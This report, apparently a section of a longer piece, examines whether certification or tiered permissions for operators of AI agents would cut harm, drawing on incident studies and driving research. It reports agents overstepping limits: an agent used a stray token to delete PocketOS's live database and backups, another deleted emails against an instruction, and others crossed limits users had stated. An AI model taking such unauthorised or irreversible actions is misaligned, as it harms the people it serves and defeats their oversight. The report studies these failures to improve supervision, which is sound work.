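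Researchers also dispute whether fatal crashes among 18-year-olds rose. Before adjustment, fatal crash rates at every age from 16 to 19 were lower under GDL. The rise at 18 appeared only after Masten, Foss and Marshall adjusted for other influences, including each state's long-term trend. McCartt and colleagues had argued that removing such trends can remove part of GDL's effect, because states tightened their laws over the same years. Masten replied that the data began ten years before the first American GDL programme, so the trends mostly reflected other causes.

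Two other studies found a rise, one of them in California. But Foss and colleagues cite four later studies that generally found no rise in crashes and no notable increase in licensing at 18 (Foss; Thompson; Zhu and colleagues; Ehsani and colleagues). Both meta-analyses of GDL also found no reliable change at 18. Two of the researchers who first reported the rise later published evidence against it. Foss, who co-wrote the 2011 study, wrote one of the four later studies, and Masten led one of the meta-analyses. A small increase at 18 remains possible, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that GDL postpones most of the deaths rather than preventing them.

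People who start driving at 18 are not safe beginners. In California, new drivers aged 18 had the highest rate of injury crashes in their first year, both before and after graduated licensing was introduced. In Ohio, people who started at 16 or 17, with graduated licensing and compulsory training, had fewer early crashes than those who started at 18 with neither.

One response is to apply the limits to beginners of any age. New Jersey applies its full scheme to new drivers over 18, and most schemes in Canada, Australia and New Zealand cover either all new drivers or those up to about 25. TRL argues that evaluations in Canada and New Zealand show benefits for new drivers of every age. Foss and colleagues are less sure that extending the existing American rules would help, because those rules did little for people who started at 17.

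## How much of the harm done by AI agents is due to their operators?

A course or test can prevent only the harm that a more competent operator would have avoided. If operators' mistakes contribute to 30 per cent of incidents, a licence that eliminated every such mistake would still leave the other 70 per cent. No licence would do that well, so the real effect is smaller:

**share of incidents prevented = share an able operator would avoid × share of those that the licence prevents**

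If the licence prevented one in five of the avoidable incidents, the total would fall by 6 per cent. This ceiling applies only to licensing for competence. A rule that bars an agent from making payments can prevent a mistaken payment whether the operator or the AI model caused the mistake.

### Incidents with several causes

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports about agents deleting, overwriting or leaking files. Most came from GitHub, where users report faults to software developers. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet hurt anyone. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels.

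| Cause | Reports | Share of 290 |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | 218 | 75% |
| Model | 168 | 58% |
| Operator's review of actions | 105 | 36% |

The three counts add up to 491, more than the number of incidents, because many incidents had more than one cause. In 80 of the 105 reports that involved the operator, the agent was running on auto-approve. In 31, including six of those 80, the permission prompt gave the operator too little information to judge the action. An operator who approves a harmless-looking command because the prompt doesn't show its effects hasn't clearly made a mistake, so 36 per cent may overstate operators' share.

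The category may also understate how much of the harm is due to operators. It covers only the approval of actions, so it misses operators who gave an agent too much access or kept no backups. Zhong and colleagues also left out reports in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action, which probably removed some of the clearest operator errors. In one case they included, a user turned off delete protection so that an agent could clear away duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. They present this as an example of harness rules that are too rigid, but turning off the protection was also a risky decision by the operator.

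### Accidents without an attacker

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers 199 incidents, not limited to files and coding, in which an action the agent chose caused the harm. All were first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 72 did real damage outside tests and demonstrations, and 62 of those 72 involved no attacker. Typically, the agent was doing its job and ran into an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live database.

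Two causes account for 44 of the 72 incidents, or 61 per cent. In 23, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong folder or recipient. In 21, it did roughly what the operator asked but took a drastic step that most organisations would require an employee to clear with someone first. Somebody had given these agents access to whatever they damaged, and a careful operator might have withheld it. But Wang and colleagues' labels describe the agent's decision and don't include operator error, so 61 per cent is at most a rough upper limit on the share due to operators.

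The researchers also rebuilt 96 of the incidents as simulations and ran current AI models in them. They took 208 runs that ended in harm, returned to the first harmful step and changed one thing at a time. Removing the task's request for that step, or the pressure to take it, at least halved the rate of harm in 63 of those runs (30 per cent). Operators write the tasks in real use, so this suggests that better instructions would sometimes help. The choice of model explained only 2 per cent of the variation in harm across the simulations, while differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75 per cent. Operators control some of those differences, including what they ask for and which accounts they connect.

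### Unclear instructions and ignored ones

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure for bad instructions in ordinary coding work. The study used an AI model to search 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and found 16,118. An unclear or incomplete instruction contributed to 15 per cent of these, while in 36 per cent the agent failed to follow an instruction it had clearly received. The cause could not be determined in 27 per cent. If unclear instructions were as common in those cases as in the rest, they would have contributed to about 21 per cent of the total.

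In 90.5 per cent of these episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Eleven did damage that was hard to reverse, about one for every 1,900 sessions. In most of those 11, the agent crossed a limit that the developer had stated explicitly. Clearer instructions may therefore do least to prevent the worst incidents, although 11 is a small number to judge by. The labels are also imperfect, since the AI model's label for the cause matched that of human experts only 72 per cent of the time.

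*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports 547 confirmed safety failures among 16,586 GitHub issues and rates 326 of them high or critical. It lists seven contributing factors, all of them shortcomings of the agent or its safeguards. The most common, present in 45 per cent of incidents, was giving too little weight to the user's instructions. The list has no category for operator error, so it isn't evidence that operators were rarely at fault. In one incident, an agent set up an oversized cloud database, and the developer noticed six months later, when a $2,400 bill arrived for something that should have cost about $30. The researchers blame the agent's lack of cost awareness, but an operator who had checked the bill after one month would have avoided most of the loss.

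*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026), a smaller study, reconstructed 30 episodes in which a coding agent did something its operator thought it couldn't or wouldn't do. In five, the operator had treated a written instruction as if the software enforced it, a mistake that a course could easily address. In another five, the operator didn't know that the agent or tool had a certain capability. In 17, a safeguard worked as designed but the operator couldn't see what it covered. A course could explain such details, but they differ between products and change with updates. In the last three, the safeguard was broken, and training would not have fixed it.

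Yan chose well-documented episodes and coded them alone, so the proportions may not hold for other episodes. Still, most of the operators were experienced developers, and none reported noticing a problem before the agent acted.

### The deleted emails

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence safety lab, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to tidy her email. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. She then gave it her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

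The real inbox was far larger. An AI model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent compresses the earlier part (compaction). Compaction lost Yue's instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails, according to Wang and colleagues. (AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which rests on one press report, mentions only an attempt to delete them.) Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success had made her overconfident.

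A course could have taught Yue that an agent may not obey an instruction given in conversation, and that an agent used only for suggestions doesn't need permission to delete anything. Following that advice would have prevented the incident. But Yue works on AI safety, so she probably knew more about it than a short course would cover and would almost certainly have passed a certification test.

Tiered permissions could have failed too, depending on how operators moved up. She had gone several weeks without trouble, and a scheme that promoted operators on that basis might have given her agent more power just before the accident. Similarly, new drivers crash most when they move from supervised practice to driving alone. Tiers would have helped if only experience with real inboxes had counted towards promotion, or if software had blocked deletions until she reached a higher level.

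### The PocketOS database

PocketOS provides software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. In April 2026 one of its coding agents, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When a login problem blocked the task, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file, according to *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026). The token was for Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. PocketOS had created it for routine work and didn't realise that it also gave access to the live system.

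The agent used the token to delete the live database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds, without anyone having to confirm it. PocketOS had to fall back on a three-month-old backup. Customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings, and staff spent the weekend rebuilding records from payments, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later recovered the data. Railway also admitted that its website allowed 48 hours to undo such a deletion, while requests from other software, like the agent's, took effect at once. It has since added the 48-hour delay to those requests.

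Training might have helped more here than in Yue's case. Standard advice is to keep credentials where an agent can't find them, check what each one allows, and store recent backups somewhere separate. Following either of the first two would probably have prevented the deletion, and a recent separate backup would have made it much less damaging. A general course would be unlikely to mention that Railway had no delay before such deletions took effect, though this information was public. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's forum about a different deletion eleven days earlier, an employee quotes the company's documentation, which warns that such deletions are permanent.

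A written test would probably have changed little, since people can know this advice and still leave an old token in a file. A practical exam that asked candidates to find the stray credentials in a project would be more relevant. A license tier that barred beginners' agents from live systems would not have helped unless software enforced it, because PocketOS didn't know that its agent could reach a live system.

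### Who writes the report

Accounts of the PocketOS deletion disagree about who was to blame. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Jer Crane, pointed to "systemic failures" at two suppliers. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributed the loss partly to the decision to give an agent access to the live system. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a user criticised Crane for leaving the key in "a random file". An AI-generated entry in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* blames the agent's "autonomous decision". Researchers could therefore attribute the same incident to the harness, the operator or the model, depending on which account they read.

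Many of the reports in these studies are complaints from users to the company that makes the agent. All 547 of Al Hasan and Biswas's incidents came from GitHub issues, as did 205 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports. People writing to a supplier have little reason to dwell on their own mistakes. The press can also wrongly blame the agent. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which a headline writer blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Companies that sell agents, by contrast, have an incentive to blame the people using them. When journalists linked an Amazon cloud outage to the company's AI coding tool, Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls.

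People also choose which incidents to report. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) analysed 163,487 Reddit posts and surveyed 73 experienced users. They concluded that neither the posts nor what users remembered unprompted reliably showed how common each kind of failure is. The users thought the most severe failures were the hardest to notice, so some serious incidents may never become public.

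Nobody knows how many tasks agents run. Wang and colleagues counted 13 incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, but the number of tasks probably rose steeply too, so the risk per task may have gone up or down. Public reports also rarely record how experienced the operator was, so nobody can yet compare the incident rates of new and experienced operators. Researchers can compare crash rates this way for drivers because licence records show when each person started.

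### The "driver error" figure

Road safety researchers have argued about a similar question for decades. The best-known figure comes from an NHTSA survey of American crashes between 2005 and 2007, which assigned the "critical reason" for 94 per cent of them to drivers. NHTSA defined the critical reason as the immediate reason for the event that led to the crash, often the last failure in a chain, and warned that it was neither the cause nor a finding of fault. If a driver brakes too late for a pedestrian, the critical reason is attributed to the driver even if the road had a high speed limit and no crossing. Yet people often quote the 94 per cent as the share of crashes caused by human error. In 2022 Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the US National Transportation Safety Board, criticised the figure for distracting from the other causes of crashes.

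An Indiana University study from 1979 allowed each crash to have several causes, as Zhong and colleagues did for agents. It found human factors in about 93 per cent of crashes, problems with the road or surroundings in about 34 per cent, and problems with the vehicle in about 13 per cent.

Driving statistics that attribute each crash to the last failure before it tend to exaggerate the driver's part, because the driver usually acts last. When harm involves an AI agent, the agent usually acts last, so statistics compiled the same way tend to understate the operator's part. Wang and colleagues, for example, chose the cause closest to the agent's decision.

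Training may not prevent much harm even when human error causes most of it. Driver error accounts for most crashes, yet school driving courses do little to prevent them. The late-night passenger limit in New South Wales prevented crashes without teaching anyone to drive better.

### How many incidents could an able operator prevent?

For this estimate, a competent operator gives an agent only the access it needs, writes clear instructions, keeps separate backups and reads permission prompts, but can't detect hidden faults in the software. The estimate excludes people who deliberately misuse agents, since greater competence would not make them safer. Estimates based on the studies vary widely depending on one's assumptions.

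| Study | Incidents an able operator might prevent | Share | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Half of the 80 on auto-approve | 14% | The operator would have stopped half of the harmful actions if asked |
| Tang and colleagues | Those with unclear instructions | 15% | A clear instruction would have prevented them all |
| Yan | 5 of 30 | 17% | The operator would have used an enforced limit instead of an instruction |
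| Zhong and colleagues | All 105 involving the operator's review | 36% | The operator would have caught every harmful action, even from a poor prompt |
| Wang and colleagues | 44 of 72 | 61% | The operator could have narrowed the agent's access in every case |

A reasonable estimate is that 15 to 60 per cent of the harm done by AI agents is due to their operators. The studies counted different things and none used a random sample of incidents, so this range is not a statistical confidence interval. The low end counts only one kind of mistake at a time, so the true figure is probably higher than 15 per cent. The high end assumes that operators can foresee every hazard and have a way to limit access, which PocketOS's experience makes doubtful. About a third seems plausible, but the evidence is too weak to rule out either end.

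If licensing prevented one in five of these avoidable incidents, total incidents would fall by 3 to 12 per cent. A 14 per cent increase in the number of tasks licensed operators run would cancel out even the larger reduction.

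## Do training and experience make people safer supervisors of AI agents?

If a capable operator could prevent about a third of the harm done by AI agents, a licence would help only to the extent that it made operators more capable. Certification tests are meant to do this through training, and tiered permissions through experience. Nobody has compared how often agents cause harm under trained and untrained operators, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning. Researchers have instead measured whether people finish their tasks, how their habits change, and whether they notice a deliberately planted danger.

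### Knowing the work

People who know a subject get better results from an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model read each transcript, rated the user's expertise at the task from novice to expert, and judged whether the session succeeded. "Verified success" also required hard evidence, such as software passing its tests or the user confirming that the work was right. The figures below compare sessions of the same kind and estimated value.

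| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate or above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

The last two rows matter most for supervision because they show who can recover a task that is going wrong. Most of the gain is between novices and intermediates, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough.

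Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not practice with agents. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but knows which rules a Python script must follow and spots the case it gets wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. By this standard, the bookkeeper chasing overdue invoices could be an expert on their first day using an agent. A general exam about AI agents wouldn't test whether the bookkeeper understands invoices, so this finding supports matching operators to work they know more than it supports a single licence.

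Anthropic's measure of expertise may exaggerate the gap. The model rated users higher partly for what they asked Claude to verify, and a user who asks for tests also produces the evidence that verified success requires. This problem affects the looser measure less, and novices still failed outright in 23 per cent of sessions, compared with 8 or 9 per cent for the others.

Knowing the subject also offers limited protection when an AI is wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong answer without explaining it, tutors also answered wrongly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent for the other participants. When participants saw only the AI's reasoning, the two groups didn't differ significantly.

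Experts also let the agent do more between instructions. In Anthropic's data, the agent took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about 12 per instruction from an expert. Much of that gap arises because experts bring different tasks. After adjustment, the number of actions rose by 9 per cent with each step up the five-point expertise scale, or about 40 per cent from bottom to top. An expert may make each action safer, but the agent takes more actions between the expert's checks.

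### Months of practice

Anthropic's (2026) Economic Index report on "learning curves" comes closer to measuring practice with AI. It used conversations from one week in February 2026 to compare people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The gap fell to about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined tasks, and was about 4 points when the analysis also controlled for the AI model, the type of use and the country.

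This could mean that people get better at using Claude. But people who got poor results in their first month may have left, and those who signed up early may have been more technically able. Anthropic acknowledges both problems. The Nebraska study of driver education had a similar weakness. A fairer test would follow the same users from their first day, including those who give up. Claude itself also judged whether each conversation had succeeded. Most of the conversations were ordinary chats in which nobody was supervising an agent.

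Neither study measured harm. An agent can finish a task and pass every test, yet also delete a folder without anyone noticing for weeks. Better performance is weak evidence of greater safety, as the long driving course in DeKalb County showed.

### How supervision changes with use

As people get used to an agent, they stop checking each action. In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users of Claude Code used full auto-approve in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by around 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent (The Decoder, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*).

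Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, reports that people with around 10 sessions of experience interrupt Claude in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 per cent. A turn is one instruction and the work that follows it.

These figures could reflect better supervision. An operator who no longer has to approve every harmless action can watch the whole task and step in when it goes wrong, much as a good manager does with a trusted employee.

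These figures could also reflect growing complacency. Someone who sees a permission prompt can refuse the action, but someone using auto-approve has to interrupt to stop it, so interruptions should rise as auto-approve use grows, even if people are no more watchful. Turns may also get longer. Suppose a new user's turn contains five actions and an experienced user's contains 12, like novices' and experts' turns in the study of expertise. Interruptions would then fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions, even though they rise from 5 to 9 per cent of turns.

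Some of the change may have nothing to do with vigilance. Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, and Anthropic notes that users may simply have been adjusting this setting to suit their preferences. The auto-approve figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by mid-February, a user had to average about five a day, and such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. To decide between the two readings, researchers would need to know how often an interruption stops something harmful and how often a harmful action goes through without one.

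### One dangerous command

An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) measured whether people stop a harmful action when they get the chance. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was about. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. (Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.)

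The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent). Auto mode, in which an AI reviewer checks each action in place of the operator, blocked 937 of them (89 per cent). The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the reviewer had let through. Giving both a veto would have blocked 89.6 per cent, barely more than the reviewer blocked alone.

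Anthropic sells this reviewer and published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers had none of their own data at risk in the test environment, and people with a real project at stake might check more carefully. The experiment also counts only dangerous commands, so a useless reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. These limitations weaken the comparison between people and the reviewer more than the finding that people approve most dangerous commands. Operators who caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did would still have approved 59 per cent of them.

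In real use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are safe, so this doesn't prove that people are careless. But they reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work. Perhaps people think harder about plans because they know what they want better than they know what a technical command will do. If so, operators may do more good by reviewing a few plans than by approving or rejecting hundreds of commands.

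### Fatigue and inexperience

The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness may not explain the whole fall, because the people who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Habit probably matters too, since someone who has approved 50 safe commands in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be safe.

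This decline took place within one session, so it is weak evidence about what happens over months of use. An operator with two years of experience may still be inattentive by the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon. The experiment didn't compare new and experienced operators, so it can't show whether experience slows the decline.

Inexperienced operators need practice, while tired ones also need a different remedy, such as a break, a colleague to take over or fewer prompts. A licence based on months of experience wouldn't prevent fatigue, just as a full driving licence doesn't prevent drowsiness. Experience could help indirectly if it taught operators to let routine actions through automatically and save their attention for the rest. But the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, when they were fresh.

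### Setting rules in advance

Operators could also decide in advance what an agent may do, before they are tired or in a hurry. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and other errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the agent tried to read the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget, and to post publicly that the user was away.

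One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approves every action | AI model filters first | Sets own rules |
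|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment, people who set their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the AI filter, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

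The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left the decision for later, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group. A rule of "never" for private information would have blocked two cases of overreach without stopping any useful action, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

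It is unclear why the rules group approved more. Perhaps having written rules made people feel they had already dealt with the danger. They felt no less in control than the other groups. The study lasted about 11 minutes, and nobody's money or data was at risk. Yan also recruited some people for the rules group after the random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

Coding users make the opposite mistake. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a permission prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A useful rule has to separate dangerous actions from routine ones, and neither the beginners in Yan's study nor many regular users seem to write such rules on their own. This skill looks teachable, and a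 short lesson before the same simulated day would be an easy way to test that.

Yan's participants did far better than the paid testers, stopping about 60 per cent of overreach when they had to approve or reject every action. They read plain descriptions of what the agent wanted to do and saw only 18 prompts, seven of which involved overreach. The testers saw a technical command, and only one of their prompts contained a planted danger. Real operators probably see harmful actions even less often, so 60 per cent likely overstates how well people would do at work.

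### Errors that nobody notices

People learn from mistakes only if they find out about them. A new driver who brakes too late gets an immediate fright, but an operator who approves an AI agent's subtle error may see nothing wrong for months and conclude in the meantime that approving it was right.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling very confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

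In interviews with 12 regular AI users, the researchers also heard that people check less after the AI does well. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became more careful after the AI cited an article that didn't exist. The interviews can't show how common this is or how long the extra care lasts, but they suggest that what operators learn depends on which errors they find out about. An operator who goes six months without a visible problem may have supervised carefully, had easy tasks, or missed mistakes that nobody has found yet.

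Checking less can also be sensible. If an agent has done the same harmless task correctly 500 times, reading every line of the 501st result is a poor use of time. Experience becomes dangerous when an operator extends that trust to a task where an error would do much more harm, as Summer Yue did when moving from a test inbox to a real one.

### Attention in partly automated cars

Drivers who use partial automation already have a job like supervising an AI agent. The system can keep a car in its lane and control its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, ten volunteers drove a Volvo with one such system, Pilot Assist. The longer they used it, the more likely they were to handle electronic devices or take both hands off the wheel. *Drivers let their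 focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, a summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that these signs of disengagement were more than twice as likely after a month as at the start.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) added two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers. It measured the share of time on major roads that drivers spent using a phone, operating the car's controls, eating, grooming or doing something similar. Group A is the original ten drivers, so only the other two groups are new evidence.

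| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

At first, Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. By the third and fourth weeks, their distraction with it had more than tripled. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start.

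The increases are based on very little driving. In the second fortnight, group A used Pilot Assist for only about an hour in total, and group B for about 36 minutes, so one driver's behavior could have changed the result. Group C used it for almost 26 hours over the month, so its high level of distraction is better established, but that level didn't rise much with experience. Reagan and colleagues also cite McDonnell and colleagues, who found that after six weeks of use, drivers had a higher mental workload with partial automation than without it, which doesn't fit a simple account in which drivers gradually become less attentive.

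All 29 drivers first had about 90 minutes of individual training, far more than most people get with a new car or a new agent, but it didn't prevent the distraction. Instructors stressed the system's limits to groups A and B and its benefits to group C, which was the most distracted. This difference in training may have mattered, but group C also had newer software and did more motorway driving, which may explain the result instead.

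Experience can also teach people to satisfy a safety check without serving its purpose. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 14 people who were new to partial automation and drove with Tesla's Autopilot. When the car detected no hands on the wheel, it showed a reminder, which escalated to alarms if the driver didn't respond. Between the first week and the fourth, reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 per cent while escalations fell by 64 per cent. The drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time, and they looked away from the road more often around the reminders, so the fall in escalations did not mean they were becoming more careful.

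Permission prompts can have the same problem. An operator who habitually presses "approve" within a second has a perfect record of responding to prompts, so a scheme that rewarded that record would promote the least attentive operators.

### Learner drivers or supervisors of automation?

Operators have two jobs, and each resembles a different kind of driving. The first is to set up the agent before it starts, by choosing the task, writing the instructions and deciding what the agent can access. This is more like learning to drive, because people have to do it themselves and practice should make them better at it. People who have used Claude longer have higher success rates, which is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

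Supervising a running agent is much more like using partial automation than like being a new driver, because the agent is nearly always right. New drivers constantly practise the skill they lack, but operators rarely have to act, so the fall in new drivers' crash rates is a poor reason to expect operators to become more vigilant with time.

The comparison with partial automation has limits too. A driver may have a second or two to react, whereas an agent stops at a permission prompt until the operator answers, so the operator has time to read the documentation or ask a colleague. The testers had this advantage and still approved most of the dangerous commands, so extra time doesn't help people who don't realise they need it. An agent on auto-approve is more like the car, because it can do damage before the operator notices.

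The studies of partial automation also measured attention rather than crashes. Reagan and colleagues say it is unclear whether drivers are safer with partial automation than without it, because the system may make up for some of the attention drivers lose when they use it. Similarly, an agent that makes few enough mistakes could cause less harm with an inattentive operator than a careful person would cause doing the task by hand.

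### Phishing training

Companies have long trained staff to spot phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Like a permission prompt, a phishing email interrupts other work and calls for a quick decision, and it usually arrives among many harmless messages that look much the same.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Over eight months, each employee received a simulated phishing email about once a month. In four of the five groups, employees who clicked on the link saw a training page. These pages were either static or interactive, and gave either general advice or advice about the email the employee had just fallen for. The fifth group saw only an error message.

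Trained employees clicked on phishing emails 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones, and their odds of clicking were 9.5 per cent lower (confidence interval 5 to 14 per cent). The wording of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 per cent of employees fell for a message about their Outlook password, but 31 per cent fell for one about holiday policy. By the end of the study, 56 per cent had clicked at least once. If training reduced the odds of approving a dangerous command by the same 9.5 per cent, Anthropic's testers would have approved about 85 per cent of dangerous commands instead of 86 per cent.

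The effect was small partly because few people read the training. More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of the sessions. Compared with others in the interactive groups, those who completed an interactive session had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking later. They may have been more conscientious, but people who completed a static page did no better than those who didn't, which suggests that the interactive exercise taught something. Employees who completed several static sessions did worse with each one, so more training was not always better.

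A certification test would at least force people to finish the course. Employees at the medical centre also had to complete security training every year, and Ho and colleagues found that those who had completed it recently were no less likely to click than those who had completed it long before. Because everyone had to take this training, the result can't rule out a benefit that lasts for years. But earlier studies found that gains on security quizzes disappeared within one to five months, and a large benefit that faded that quickly should have been visible here.

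These results follow the pattern of driver education. People do better on tests soon after a course, often in laboratory studies with volunteers, but then behave much as before in ordinary life. In an earlier trial of similar phishing exercises with 14,000 employees, Lain and colleagues found that the trained employees did worse. The same team later found that training worked no better than emails warning of the consequences of failing again, so much of the benefit may come from the reminder.

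### Training people to oversee AI

Training for agent operators has much less evidence behind it. Recent trials of AI literacy don't measure how safely people supervise agents. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people took an interactive lesson in which they played a language model in training. They then rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 points on average, compared with 51.4 in the control group. Some confident participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed silent defects, which is a reason not to treat higher self-ratings as a sign that people catch more errors.

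Koyuturk et al. (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, designed training closer to an operator's job. Everyone watched a short video on AI literacy, and one group also learned how to notice when an AI was merely agreeing with them and how to question it. The researchers then scored how well people ranked items in survival scenarios with an AI's help. The task tests whether people can judge advice, which is part of supervision, but nobody had to limit an agent's access or stop it from acting.

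Better training might be more like a drill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the operator catches them. This would give operators feedback they don't get when real mistakes go unnoticed. The paper also suggests regular practice at doing the task without AI, lessons in recognising when one's attention is slipping, and shifts, so that nobody supervises for too long.

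The phishing trial suggests that planted errors may not train operators much. A simulated phishing email is also a planted error, followed by a lesson for anyone who misses it, and monthly drills of this kind reduced failures only slightly. The drills were much more useful for measurement, since they revealed that more than half of the staff would eventually click. Planted errors might likewise do more to show which operators are still paying attention than to make them attentive. Unlike an exam taken once, they could test operators during real work, including on the sixtieth prompt of the day.

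## Would tiered permissions for agent users outperform a certification test?

If neither training nor practice makes operators much more watchful, tiered permissions would have to work mainly by keeping beginners out of the most dangerous situations, as graduated driving licences do. But limits may only postpone the dangerous tasks, so whether tiered permissions outperform a certification test depends on who eventually does those tasks and how safely.

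### A three-tier scheme

The scheme below follows the three stages of graduated driver licensing (GDL). Its numbers are illustrative, since no study has tested particular values. To move up a stage, operators must catch errors planted in their agents' work.

| | Tier 1: learner | Tier 2: intermediate | Tier 3: full |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent may touch | Test data and copies of real files | Real data, but only through actions that someone can undo | Also payments, publishing and live systems |
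| High-stakes tasks | None | Only if a tier 3 operator approves each one | Yes |
| Longest run without a check by the operator | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 8 hours, but never through a high-stakes step |
| Requirements for promotion | 4 weeks, 20 tasks, and 8 of 10 planted errors caught | 3 months, 10 high-stakes tasks approved by a tier 3 operator, and 8 of 10 planted errors caught | |

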